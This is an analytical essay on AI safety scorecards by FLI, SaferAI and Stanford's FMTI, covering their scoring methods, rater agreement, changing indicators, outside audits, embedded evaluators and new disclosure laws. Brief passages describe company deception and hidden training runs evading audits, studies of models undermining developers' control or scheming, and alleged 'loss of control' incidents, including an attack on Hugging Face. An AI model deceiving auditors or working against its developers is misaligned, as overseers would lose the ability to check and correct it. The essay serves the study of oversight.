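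The critique quotes correspondence in which the FMTI team answered some of these points. The team said that releasing model weights helped a developer on six indicators. EleutherAI pointed out that OpenAI had earned five of those six points for GPT-4 without releasing its weights, which seems a strong rebuttal.

The team replied that a developer could earn points on user data by stating that it did not store or sell any. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to penalise researchers for not denying things they had never done. The team has the better argument for future models, since such a statement is easy to add and readers would not have to guess. But BLOOM-Z's developers had finished before the index existed and could not have known which statements would earn points.

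Later editions dealt with much of this. From 2024 the team asked companies to write their own reports, which makes it less likely that assessors will overlook a document. For 2025, Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators so heavily that only nine of the 100 stayed the same:

| EleutherAI's complaint in 2023 | The 2025 edition |
|---|---|
| Research projects cannot answer questions meant for companies | Scores companies only |
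| Developers of open models cannot know who uses them | Limits several usage questions to channels for which the developer has data |
| Developers who rent computers may not know the energy used | Gives the point if the developer says so and names the company that has the figure |
| Vague paperwork earns points | Requires more specific answers, such as the abilities a developer trained for, where "text generation" used to be enough |

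Wan and colleagues attribute the changes to experience with earlier editions, conversations with companies and developments in AI, so it is unclear how much EleutherAI's criticism contributed.

Results from 2025 suggest that releasing a model's weights no longer keeps a company from scoring well on the index. IBM, which releases its model's weights, has the highest score in the index's history. But three other open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30.

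The complaint about paperwork is harder to dismiss, because Wan and colleagues themselves conclude that scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put in. This would be a serious flaw in a safety rating, but it matters less in an index of disclosure if the extra effort produces facts outsiders can use, such as a list of the five largest sources of licensed data.

### Mistral's objection to FLI

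Mistral made a related complaint when it came last in FLI's Summer 2026 index. It told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to an AFP report carried by NDTV. Mistral develops open models that users can download and modify. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told AFP that FLI had contacted Mistral "many, many times" and that the company had not answered its survey. Answering the survey would have let Mistral explain itself but would not have changed the indicators, so Tegmark's response does not resolve the objection.

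The objection has some merit. For example, one of FLI's indicators is whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further). A company can control this when it runs the model on its own servers, but has far less control once people have downloaded the model.

But most of the index has little to do with openness. Mistral could publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy whether or not its models are open. Testing for dangerous capabilities before release arguably matters more for an open model, because the developer cannot recall it afterwards. Mistral got an F in five of the six domains and a D- in the other, information sharing. Without the current harms domain, which includes the fine-tuning indicator, it would still have four Fs and a D-.

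Openness seems to explain little of Mistral's last place. Two other open developers, Z.ai and Alibaba, scored more than twice Mistral's 0.33, though their grades were still poor. Mistral's own models are also not all open. Wan and colleagues listed its 2025 flagship, Mistral Medium 3, as available only through the company's online interface.

FLI could settle this by asking its reviewers to regrade the open developers without the indicators that assume the developer controls the model. It could also give reviewers a short guide to open models, like the one it provides on Chinese regulation.

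### What an audit could add

Even with better indicators, companies' safety claims would need to be checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts do this using secure access to non-public information. It sets out four levels of assurance, ranging from one at which auditors rely heavily on what a company tells them to one at which they would notice if the company was trying to deceive them.

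| Level | Length and access | Can detect | Would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documentation | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to systems, decision records and interviews with staff | Careless work; cherry-picked results; rules that staff ignore in the areas examined | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
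| 3, high | Years; full access to models, staff and decisions | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

To see how the levels differ, suppose a company states that it tests every model for its ability to help with cyberattacks and releases only those that pass. FLI can record the statement and look for the results in a system card. At level 1, auditors would run their own tests on a model. At level 2, they would repeat some of the company's tests and read the release records to see whether staff had released only models that passed. At level 3, they could also check whether the company had trained a major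 model it never mentioned.

A level 1 audit would therefore not answer the objection that a company's documents may not show what it does in practice. Answering it takes at least a level 2 audit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the peak of current practice and recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027, and level 4 in late 2027, if companies and funders invested heavily.

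They also warn against judging a whole company by one part of it. A model may pass every test even though staff use a version without safeguards internally or the company protects the weights badly. The warning applies to FLI's index too, since its risk assessment grades concern each company's flagship model. Audit findings can go out of date within days or weeks as a company changes its systems, so a yearly report that cites an audit should state which version the auditors examined and when.

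Brundage and colleagues describe their cost figures as very uncertain, and many of them work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from more auditing. Even at half their estimates, auditing nine companies at level 2 would cost $4.5 million a round, so most scorecard publishers will have to use other people's audits.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The incidents of summer 2026 made companies more willing to give outsiders access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual practice, testing a finished model shortly before release, could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss risks from a company's internal use of models and from its procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs. Apollo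 Research conducts evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the Hugging Face attack is good evidence for it.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators with "employee-like access", and Anthropic committed to bringing them in. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that "we will do the same", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. By late November, each company had named its first evaluators.

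| Company | Evaluator | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assess risks, with access like that of the company's own risk teams |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report |
| Anthropic | Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Test models and whether they behave as intended |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control |
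| OpenAI | Transluce, a research organisation | Six weeks reviewing the company's own tests of model behaviour |
| OpenAI | METR | Assess alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Goodfire, which studies how models work internally | Examine models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic goes furthest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced it on 15 October and explained that some safety evidence is too sensitive to publish, so outsiders should see it and report their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged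 information or the design of the models.

The hardest issue has been what evaluators can publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over this because they feared leaking trade secrets. Under the final terms, Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practice. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. SecureBio, by contrast, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

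Redactions can still leave readers unable to judge a finding, as happened with the main estimate in METR's November report on Anthropic's research.

OpenAI gives its evaluators narrower access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named all four evaluators on 16 November. The company gives each one access based on "what each evaluation needs" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), which can include source code, training data and unreleased versions of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He seems right, since an employee's access is not limited to what a single task needs. OpenAI may still expand access, since it calls this a first phase.

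Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that Apollo's agreement lets its staff publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. This term is especially useful to outside readers because, if OpenAI withheld something that mattered, they could at least learn that the assessment had a gap.

Evaluators' independence also varies. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Accenture is large enough that the fees may not make it dependent, but it still has more to lose from an embarrassing report than a non-profit with no other business at Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open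 letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

These projects will take time to produce evidence. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* appeared on 13 November, so a six-week pilot could not end before late December even if it started that day. Apollo's four-month project would run until at least mid-March 2027.

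When the findings appear, they will make it harder for scorecards to compare companies fairly. Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI will probably find faults that nobody has had a chance to look for at xAI or DeepSeek. If reviewers only count known faults, they will penalize the companies that let outsiders in. A scorecard could reduce this effect by giving each company one grade for how deeply outsiders have examined it and another for what they found.

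### What the law will make public

Laws can require evidence from companies that would not volunteer it, as California's SB 53 has done since it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. If they materially change a framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. This should make it much easier to spot the undocumented revisions that SaferAI's researchers complained about in 2025. With each new frontier model, these developers must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators took part.

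SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the company's own framework. FLI's assumption that official reports are truthful is therefore somewhat safer than before, at least for companies the law covers. But the law does not require an independent audit, and companies may redact trade secrets and security details. Their summaries of risks from internal use go to the state and stay confidential.

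From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish safety information, though much of it will probably repeat what they already publish for California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may add more, because it is due to issue yearly reports. Illinois has a third such law, SB 315.

The EU's Code of Practice asks for more detail but makes less of it public. Developers that sign it must write a framework and a report on each model with systemic risk (the EU's term for the most capable models), and must generally have outsiders evaluate these models. The frameworks and reports go to the EU AI Office, which gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for such models in August 2026. Companies have to publish summaries only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Reporters outside government may therefore learn more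 from what the office decides to publish than from the companies.

New legal duties seem to lead companies to publish more safety documents, though not always better ones. FLI found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Reviewers still complained that the frameworks rarely quantified the level of risk that would trigger action, and that it was often unclear who could stop a release. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral still had no published framework.

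Courts may produce evidence that none of these laws would. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that the attorney general claims the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest this allegation. But the court can order the company to hand over internal records, and some of them may become public if the case goes to trial.

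## Turning evidence into scores and comparing years

Publishers with the same evidence can give a company different scores. FLI asks experts for letter grades, SaferAI combines weighted percentages, and the FMTI team counts points. The method matters most when two companies have similar scores or when a score changes slightly between editions.

### Letter grades from a panel

For the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) sent its grading sheets and survey answers to seven experts on 3 June 2026. Each expert graded companies only in domains they knew about, so some domains had fewer than seven graders. The sheets define each grade in absolute terms, so all nine companies could in principle get an A. FLI converts the letters to the numbers that US universities use, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averages the grades within each domain and then averages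 the six domain scores.

FLI sets no weights for the indicators within a domain. The governance and accountability domain, for instance, has one indicator on company structure and three on whistleblowing. Suppose two reviewers agree that a company deserves a B (3.0) on structure and a D (1.0) on each whistleblowing indicator. A reviewer who counts all four equally arrives at 1.5, a D+. A reviewer who thinks structure matters as much as the other three together arrives at 2.0, a C. Readers who see only the average of the reviewers' grades cannot tell that the two disagree only about how much each indicator matters.

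FLI wants experts to emphasise what they consider critical, and it acknowledges that this makes grading less consistent. Its approach is defensible, since equal weights would be a judgement too. But FLI fixes the weights of the domains, so an indicator can count for more simply because its domain has fewer of them. Governance has four indicators and information sharing has ten, so if reviewers count indicators equally within each domain, a governance indicator is worth 1/24 of the overall score and an information sharing indicator only 1/60. The three governance indicators on whistleblowing would then make up an eighth of a company's score.

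### Percentages from a checklist

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies on 65 criteria. Each criterion has a checklist, and the possible scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A framework that barely mentions a practice gets 10%, while one that describes it reasonably well but leaves important gaps gets 50%. A company that writes "we may consider" scores lower than one that writes "we will".

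SaferAI weights the criteria by how important it considers them and gives equal weight to four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Anthropic's overall score is therefore (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4, or 34%, and OpenAI's is (32 + 28 + 38 + 35) / 4, or 33%.

Anthropic's one-point lead depends on the weight SaferAI gives to governance. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total, instead of 25%, and the other dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would come first. SaferAI's choice of weights is reasonable, but Anthropic's lead means little because it depends on that choice.

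The other ten companies scored much lower. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped to write, came third with 24%, followed by Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and Nvidia 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%.

| Dimension | Highest score | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
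| Risk analysis and evaluation | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues calculated the last column by taking the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and combining these scores using the same weights. Governance has the largest gap between this figure and the median. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, but the median was zero.

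Risk analysis is the area where companies would gain least from copying their peers. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and none scored above 10% on committing to look for kinds of risk it had not already thought of.

SaferAI's scores show whether a framework describes a process, but not whether the process is good. A company can score well for setting a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model.

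### Points for disclosure

The FMTI has the simplest method. Each of its 100 indicators is worth one point, with no partial credit. Two team members independently score every indicator and discuss any differences until they agree. The companies can then respond before the scores become final.

FMTI indicators are weighted equally, so topics with more indicators count for more in the total score. Twelve indicators cover how a developer acquires its training data and five cover the model's risks, so a developer can earn more points for disclosing the former than the latter. That may suit an index of transparency, but it is another reason not to read FMTI scores as safety scores.

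### How often raters agree

Only the FMTI team reports how often its scorers agreed. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues had 1,300 pairs of scores (13 companies on 100 indicators), and the two scorers agreed on 89.4% of them. Agreement was 85.2% for the 2023 edition and 85.3% for 2024.

Some of this agreement is luck, which Cohen's kappa can allow for. The average score before companies responded was about 31, since responses added 9.7 points and the final average was 40.7. If both scorers awarded points at that rate, they would agree by chance on 0.31² + 0.69², or about 57% of indicators. Then

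κ = (0.894 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) ≈ 0.75

This is good agreement for work of this kind, but less impressive than 89.4% sounds.

The 138 disagreements between scorers, an average of 10.6 per company, also give a rough idea of how precise the scores are. If the scorers had settled each one by tossing a coin, a company's total would have a standard deviation of √(10.6 × 0.25), or about 1.6 points. DeepSeek's lead over Meta, 32 to 31, is therefore too small to be meaningful. The gap between Anthropic (46) and OpenAI (35) is far too large for scorer disagreement to explain. This estimate does not account for evidence that both scorers missed.

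At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two colleagues then reviewed everything, and the group revised scores until few disagreements remained. SaferAI cannot calculate an agreement rate because no two people scored the same frameworks independently. It publishes a quotation and its reasoning for every score, more than 100,000 words in all. Readers can therefore check any of the 780 scores, but they cannot tell how many another team would have scored differently.

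Readers know least about how much FLI's reviewers agree. FLI keeps individual grades confidential and gives no measure of agreement when it describes its method. A domain score of 2.0 could come from seven Cs or from three As, two Ds and two Fs. Comments in the report give only hints. On risk assessment, for instance, two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the widest range of risks, while another praised Anthropic's tests for scheming, where a model secretly works against its developers.

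Confidentiality probably helps reviewers grade frankly, especially those who work with these companies in other ways. But FLI could publish the spread of grades for each domain without naming the reviewers.

| | FLI | SaferAI | FMTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What raters score | 6 domains | 65 criteria | 100 indicators |
| Scale | A+ to F | Seven steps from 0 to 100% | 0 or 1 |
| Who scores | Seven experts, not all in every domain | One scorer per dimension, then two reviewers | Two scorers per indicator |
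| Weights | Each reviewer's own within a domain; domains equal | Set for each criterion; dimensions equal | All indicators equal |
| Agreement | Not published | No independent double scoring | 89.4% |
| Published reasons | Selected comments | For every score | For every score |

### OpenAI's fall from C+ to C

FLI rounds overall scores down to the nearest grade. A C+ starts at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7, so in Summer 2026 OpenAI's 2.28 became a C and Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+.

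OpenAI scored 2.31, a C+, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Six months later, its score had fallen by 0.03, which lowered its grade to a C, and the scorecard marked the change with a downward arrow. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade remained a C.

The Future of Life Institute grades a score of 2.28 as a C+ in one passage of its results and as a C on its scorecard. Readers cannot tell which is right from the institute's web page alone, because the scale there gives values only for letter grades without a plus or minus.

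OpenAI needed 0.02 more to keep its C+. If all seven reviewers had graded all six domains, its score would be the average of 42 grades, and raising one of them from C to C+ would add 0.3 / 42, or about 0.007. OpenAI would then have needed three such changes to keep its C+, and Anthropic would have needed six to get a B-. With four reviewers per domain, OpenAI would have needed two and Anthropic four.

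The panel also changed between the two editions. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left, and Robert Trager joined. Suppose the six reviewers who stayed gave OpenAI the same scores both times, averaging 2.30, while the two who left had averaged 2.34 and the new reviewer gave 2.16. The overall score would then drop from 2.31 to 2.28 even though no reviewer had changed their mind. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published figures cannot rule it out.

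OpenAI's grade fell from B to C+ for risk assessment, from C+ to C for governance, and from B to B- for information sharing. Its grades for current harms and existential safety each rose by one step. FLI's report highlights that OpenAI now leads on risk assessment, but OpenAI took the lead despite its lower grade because Anthropic's grade also fell from B to C+.

### Three editions side by side

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) makes it possible to follow seven companies over a year.

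| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |

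Axios reported that Meta had improved from sixth place to fourth and that xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. But only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth in the winter edition. Meta would have come fourth in summer even with its old score of 1.10, because the next company scored 0.88. Its higher rank is therefore not evidence of improvement, although its higher score is some evidence. xAI's score fell by 0.52 points, far more than a few borderline grades could explain.

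DeepSeek's score almost tripled in the winter edition and then more than halved. The company may have changed somewhat, as FLI noted in winter that DeepSeek employees had become more outspoken about frontier risks. But DeepSeek publishes very little about safety, so a swing this large probably reflects differences in how reviewers treat missing evidence more than changes at the company. FLI could test this by checking whether the reviewers who served on both panels changed their grades as much as the average did.

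### Do the rankings agree?

Eight companies appear in both FLI's Summer 2026 index and the 2025 FMTI. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly the two indexes rank them. It is 1 if the rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here d is the difference between a company's two ranks, and n is the number of companies.

| Company | FLI score (rank) | FMTI score (rank) | d |
|---|---|---|---|
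| Anthropic | 2.66 (1) | 46 (1) | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (2) | 35 (3) | 1 |
| Google | 2.01 (3) | 41 (2) | 1 |
| Meta | 1.32 (4) | 31 (5) | 1 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 (5) | 26 (6) | 1 |
| xAI | 0.65 (6) | 14 (8) | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (7) | 32 (4) | 3 |
| Mistral | 0.33 (8) | 18 (7) | 1 |

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × 63) ≈ 0.79

One passage in Wan and colleagues' paper gives Anthropic 43 points and Meta 28, but elsewhere the paper gives 46 and 31. The table uses the second pair because only it fits the published average. The ranks are the same either way.

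The correlation of 0.79 is high mostly because both publishers put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google above the other five companies. Among those five, the correlation is only 0.2. Leaving out DeepSeek would raise the correlation for the remaining seven companies to 0.93. A correlation based on only eight companies is weak evidence.

The dates also differ, since the FMTI assessed companies' flagship models as of May 2025 and FLI gathered evidence until June 2026, but this seems to matter little. For the seven companies scored in both the FMTI and FLI's winter edition, the FMTI scores have a correlation of 0.71 with the winter scores, which are closer in time, and 0.75 with the summer scores.

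The difference in subject matters more. FLI's scores depend on what companies disclose, and one of its domains covers information sharing, so the scores should correlate somewhat with an index of disclosure. As with the Global Health Security Index, even close agreement with another measure would not show that either ranking tracks the real outcome.

SaferAI's ranking correlates at 0.90 with FLI's summer ranking across five shared companies, and at 0.54 with the FMTI across six. The first correlation is higher partly because FLI reuses SaferAI's indicators.

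### Why ratings diverge

Investors had a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental and social performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, 2022) compared six rating agencies and found that correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.79 for eight AI companies, because they are correlations between scores rather than ranks and cover hundreds of firms.

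The study's main contribution was to work out where the disagreement came from. Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories and separated three sources:

- Scope, when one agency rates something that another leaves out, such as lobbying.
- Measurement, when agencies rate the same thing with different indicators, such as labour practices by staff turnover or by the number of lawsuits.
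- Weight, when they disagree about how much something should count.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. Differences in measurement are harder for investors to resolve than differences in weight. Investors can change an agency's weights if they disagree with them, but when two agencies give opposite answers on labour practices, they have to find out which is right.

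Differences in scope explain much of the disagreement among AI scorecards. For example, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI looked only at safety frameworks, and Meta's was more explicit about how harm might occur and how the company would monitor its models after release. AI Lab Watch also considered other safety work.

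Scores can also differ because reviewers measure the same thing differently. The safety frameworks domain in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) winter scorecard covers the same four dimensions as SaferAI's study, so the two should hardly differ in scope. Yet FLI gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+, a full letter apart, while SaferAI scored them within a percentage point of each other. Different weights are unlikely to explain the gap, since SaferAI put Meta ahead on three of the four dimensions and Google DeepMind ahead only on risk treatment, by 27% to 20%. FLI's reviewers probably read the same frameworks differently than SaferAI did.

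One possible reason is what Berg and colleagues call the rater effect. Agencies that thought well of a firm overall tended to give it better marks in individual categories. A reviewer who respects Google DeepMind's research might also grade its framework generously. Researchers could test for this in FLI's index if they had each reviewer's grades, even with the reviewers' names removed.

### The FMTI's fall from 58 to 40

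The average FMTI score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues shorten to 40 and Stanford CRFM rounds to 41. The list of companies, the indicators and the way the team gathered evidence all changed between the two years, so the drop alone doesn't show that a typical company became much less open.

Four of the 13 companies were new in 2025: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). They averaged 21.5. The nine companies that the team had also scored in 2024 averaged 49.2, down from about 55 the year before.

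| Companies | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scored that year | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Nine scored in 2024 and 2025 | | 54.4 to 55.3 | 49.2 |
| Seven of these that wrote their own report both times | | 54.9 to 56.0 | 54.1 |
| Six scored in all three editions | 35.8 | 52.5 to 53.8 | 43.0 |

The figures for 2024 are ranges because Stanford CRFM does not give AI21 Labs' exact score for that year. It says only that the score later fell by less than 10 points, to 66.

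Low-scoring newcomers account for about 8.5 points of the 17-point fall. About 3 more points come from the absence of five companies that the team scored in 2024 but not in 2025, which had a higher average than the others. The nine companies scored in both years account for only 5 or 6 points.

Even that remainder is hard to interpret. Seven of the nine companies wrote their own reports in both years, and their average score barely changed. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024, but the FMTI team wrote them in 2025. Company-written reports tend to score much higher, partly because only a company can disclose its unpublished information. Some of Mistral's 37-point fall may therefore reflect its lack of response to the FMTI team more than any change in what it tells the public.

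Announcing that nothing had changed would be just as misleading. The average for the seven companies stayed level only because IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16. The other five scores all fell, Meta's by 29 points. Leaving out companies that stopped cooperating also removes some of those most likely to have become secretive.

The indicators also changed. Nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and 36 were revised, some of which the team had deliberately made harder. A company that disclosed exactly as much as before could therefore lose points.

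The strongest evidence of a real decline comes from specific information that companies stopped disclosing. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Neither harder indicators nor new companies can explain these cases. Wan and colleagues also list Mistral's move from an open flagship model to a closed one, though this was a change in its product as much as in its transparency.

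The six companies that appear in every edition gained about 7 points on average over the whole period. Wan and colleagues write that scores returned to 2023 levels, which is true of the overall average but not of these six.

FLI's index has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its average overall score fell from 1.56 in winter to 1.27 in summer. For the eight companies in both editions, it fell only to 1.39, and adding Mistral accounts for the rest of the drop.

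### When standards rise unannounced

Readers can at least see from a published list of new indicators that the rules have changed. Graders can also become stricter without changing any rule, and human rights researchers have argued for over a decade about how to detect this.

Every year, the US State Department and Amnesty International report on abuses such as torture, and academics turn the reports into scores for each country. These scores had shown little improvement since the late 1970s. In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), Christopher Fariss argued that monitors had come to look harder and expect more, so a government whose behavior hadn't changed would get a worse report than before.

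A simplified version of his model shows how this works. Let θ be a government's true respect for rights, and let c be the level it needs for a good score in year t:

score is good if θ > c(t)

If θ rises from 2.1 to 2.4 while c rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the government has improved but loses its good score. Nobody can observe θ or c directly, so Fariss needed a fixed reference. He assumed that the standard for recording events such as mass killings had not changed, and let the standard behind the yearly reports vary. Under that assumption, he found that respect for rights had improved.

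David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov challenged Fariss's model in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018). They replaced the data on lesser abuses, including torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers, and the model still produced the same upward trend. The trend evidently came from the data on mass killings, which are rare. It disappeared when they gave all the indicators similar influence.

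Fariss (2019) replied in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time* that his critics had looked for the changing standard in how academics code the reports, when his argument was about how monitors write them. That is a fair answer to part of the criticism, but the test with random numbers still shows that his trend depends heavily on what he holds fixed. Mass killings can also decline without torture declining.

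Anthropic's three nearly identical scores from FLI are also hard to interpret. The company's safety practice may not have changed, or it may have improved while reviewers came to expect more because its models had become more dangerous. Higher expectations would be reasonable, since precautions that were adequate for a weak model may be inadequate for one that can break into computer systems. But if expectations did rise, the similar scores don't show that the company's performance stayed the same.

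FLI could look for such a shift by including an old grading sheet among the new ones, with the company's name and dates removed. If reviewers graded it lower than the previous panel had, the standard has probably risen. Some reviewers would recognise the company from its policies, so the test would work better with a less famous company. The FMTI team already has nine unchanged indicators it could use to compare years, though nine may be too few to represent a hundred. As in Fariss's case, the trend would depend on what those indicators cover.

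### Keeping editions comparable

When a publisher changes its indicators, it can score one edition under both the old rules and the new ones. The total change then splits into two parts:

new score this year − old score last year = (old score this year − old score last year) + (new score this year − old score this year)

The first bracket is the change in the companies, and the second is the effect of the new rules. The nine companies that the FMTI scored in both years averaged 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025. Suppose they would have averaged 53 in 2025 under the old rules. Then 2 points of the 6-point drop would be due to the companies disclosing less, and 4 to the test becoming harder.

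Double scoring takes time, and the evidence has to cover both sets of questions. The companies' 2025 reports answered the new questions, so the FMTI team could not just apply the old ones afterwards, but it could ask a few companies to answer both sets. FLI changed much less, adding two indicators to its current harms domain. However, its reviewers grade each domain as a whole, so nobody can subtract the new indicators later. FLI would need to ask reviewers to grade current harms a second time without the new indicators, which adds one grade per company.

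Comparing the same companies across years requires no new scoring, because the publisher already has the scores. Wan and colleagues usefully chart the nine-company and six-company comparisons, but their abstract gives only the fall from 58 to 40. Putting the average for repeat companies beside the overall average would prevent most misreadings. Publishers should still explain which companies dropped out and why.

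A change log should record changes in the sources used for scoring as well as changes in the indicators. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on all public documents, including system cards, while its 2025 study used only safety frameworks. A company's percentages from the two years are therefore not comparable, even where the criteria look alike. The log should also list changes to the panel, corrections to published scores and the version of each document that the graders read. For example, Anthropic's score of 34% applies to its May 2025 policy, not to the February 2026 version.

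Publishing a range with each score would discourage readers from treating tiny changes as news. FLI could print the spread of reviewers' grades and show an arrow only when a score moves by more than a stated amount. It could also report how much returning reviewers' grades changed. It should not publish those reviewers' average, because with one newcomer on a panel of seven, anyone could combine that average with the overall one to work out the newcomer's grades.

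## Independence, funding and bias

Scores can be comparable from year to year and still be consistently biased in one direction. A publisher's aims can affect what it measures, and its donors may have an interest in the results. The publisher also chooses the graders, and it may be lenient with companies whose cooperation it needs.

A panel that thinks the whole industry is reckless will give every company low grades, but it may still rank them correctly. A grader who favours one company can change the ranking while the average looks normal. Favouritism is therefore the main concern for a reader who wants to know whether Anthropic is more careful than Meta, while severity matters more for someone who quotes the top grade of C+ as proof that the industry is failing.

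### Should a campaigner grade companies?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has firm views on the companies it grades. It campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at almost all mental work, until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. FLI lists its October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for this ban, among its projects, alongside the index. In March 2026 it also announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies that will produce a form for reporting harm from AI.

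Critics of such a publisher can reasonably argue that an organisation that wants to stop companies from building a product has a reason to find those companies unsafe, because low grades help its campaign. Even if nobody cheats, the choice of questions can introduce much of the bias. A reader can check every fact about whistleblowing or plans for superhuman AI without noticing that no indicator covers, for example, how often a company's safeguards block harmless requests. Most readers won't check even the facts and have to rely on the publisher's reputation, which an opponent of FLI has little reason to trust.

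The opposing argument starts from the shortage of neutral experts. Almost everyone who knows enough to judge a frontier company has strong opinions about AI, has worked for a developer or depends on one for data. A publisher that states its position at least lets readers adjust for its bias. If it also publishes its evidence, its motives matter less, because a system card contains the same words whoever quotes it. A biased publisher is also more believable when it reports something inconvenient, as FLI did when it ranked Anthropic above all its rivals.

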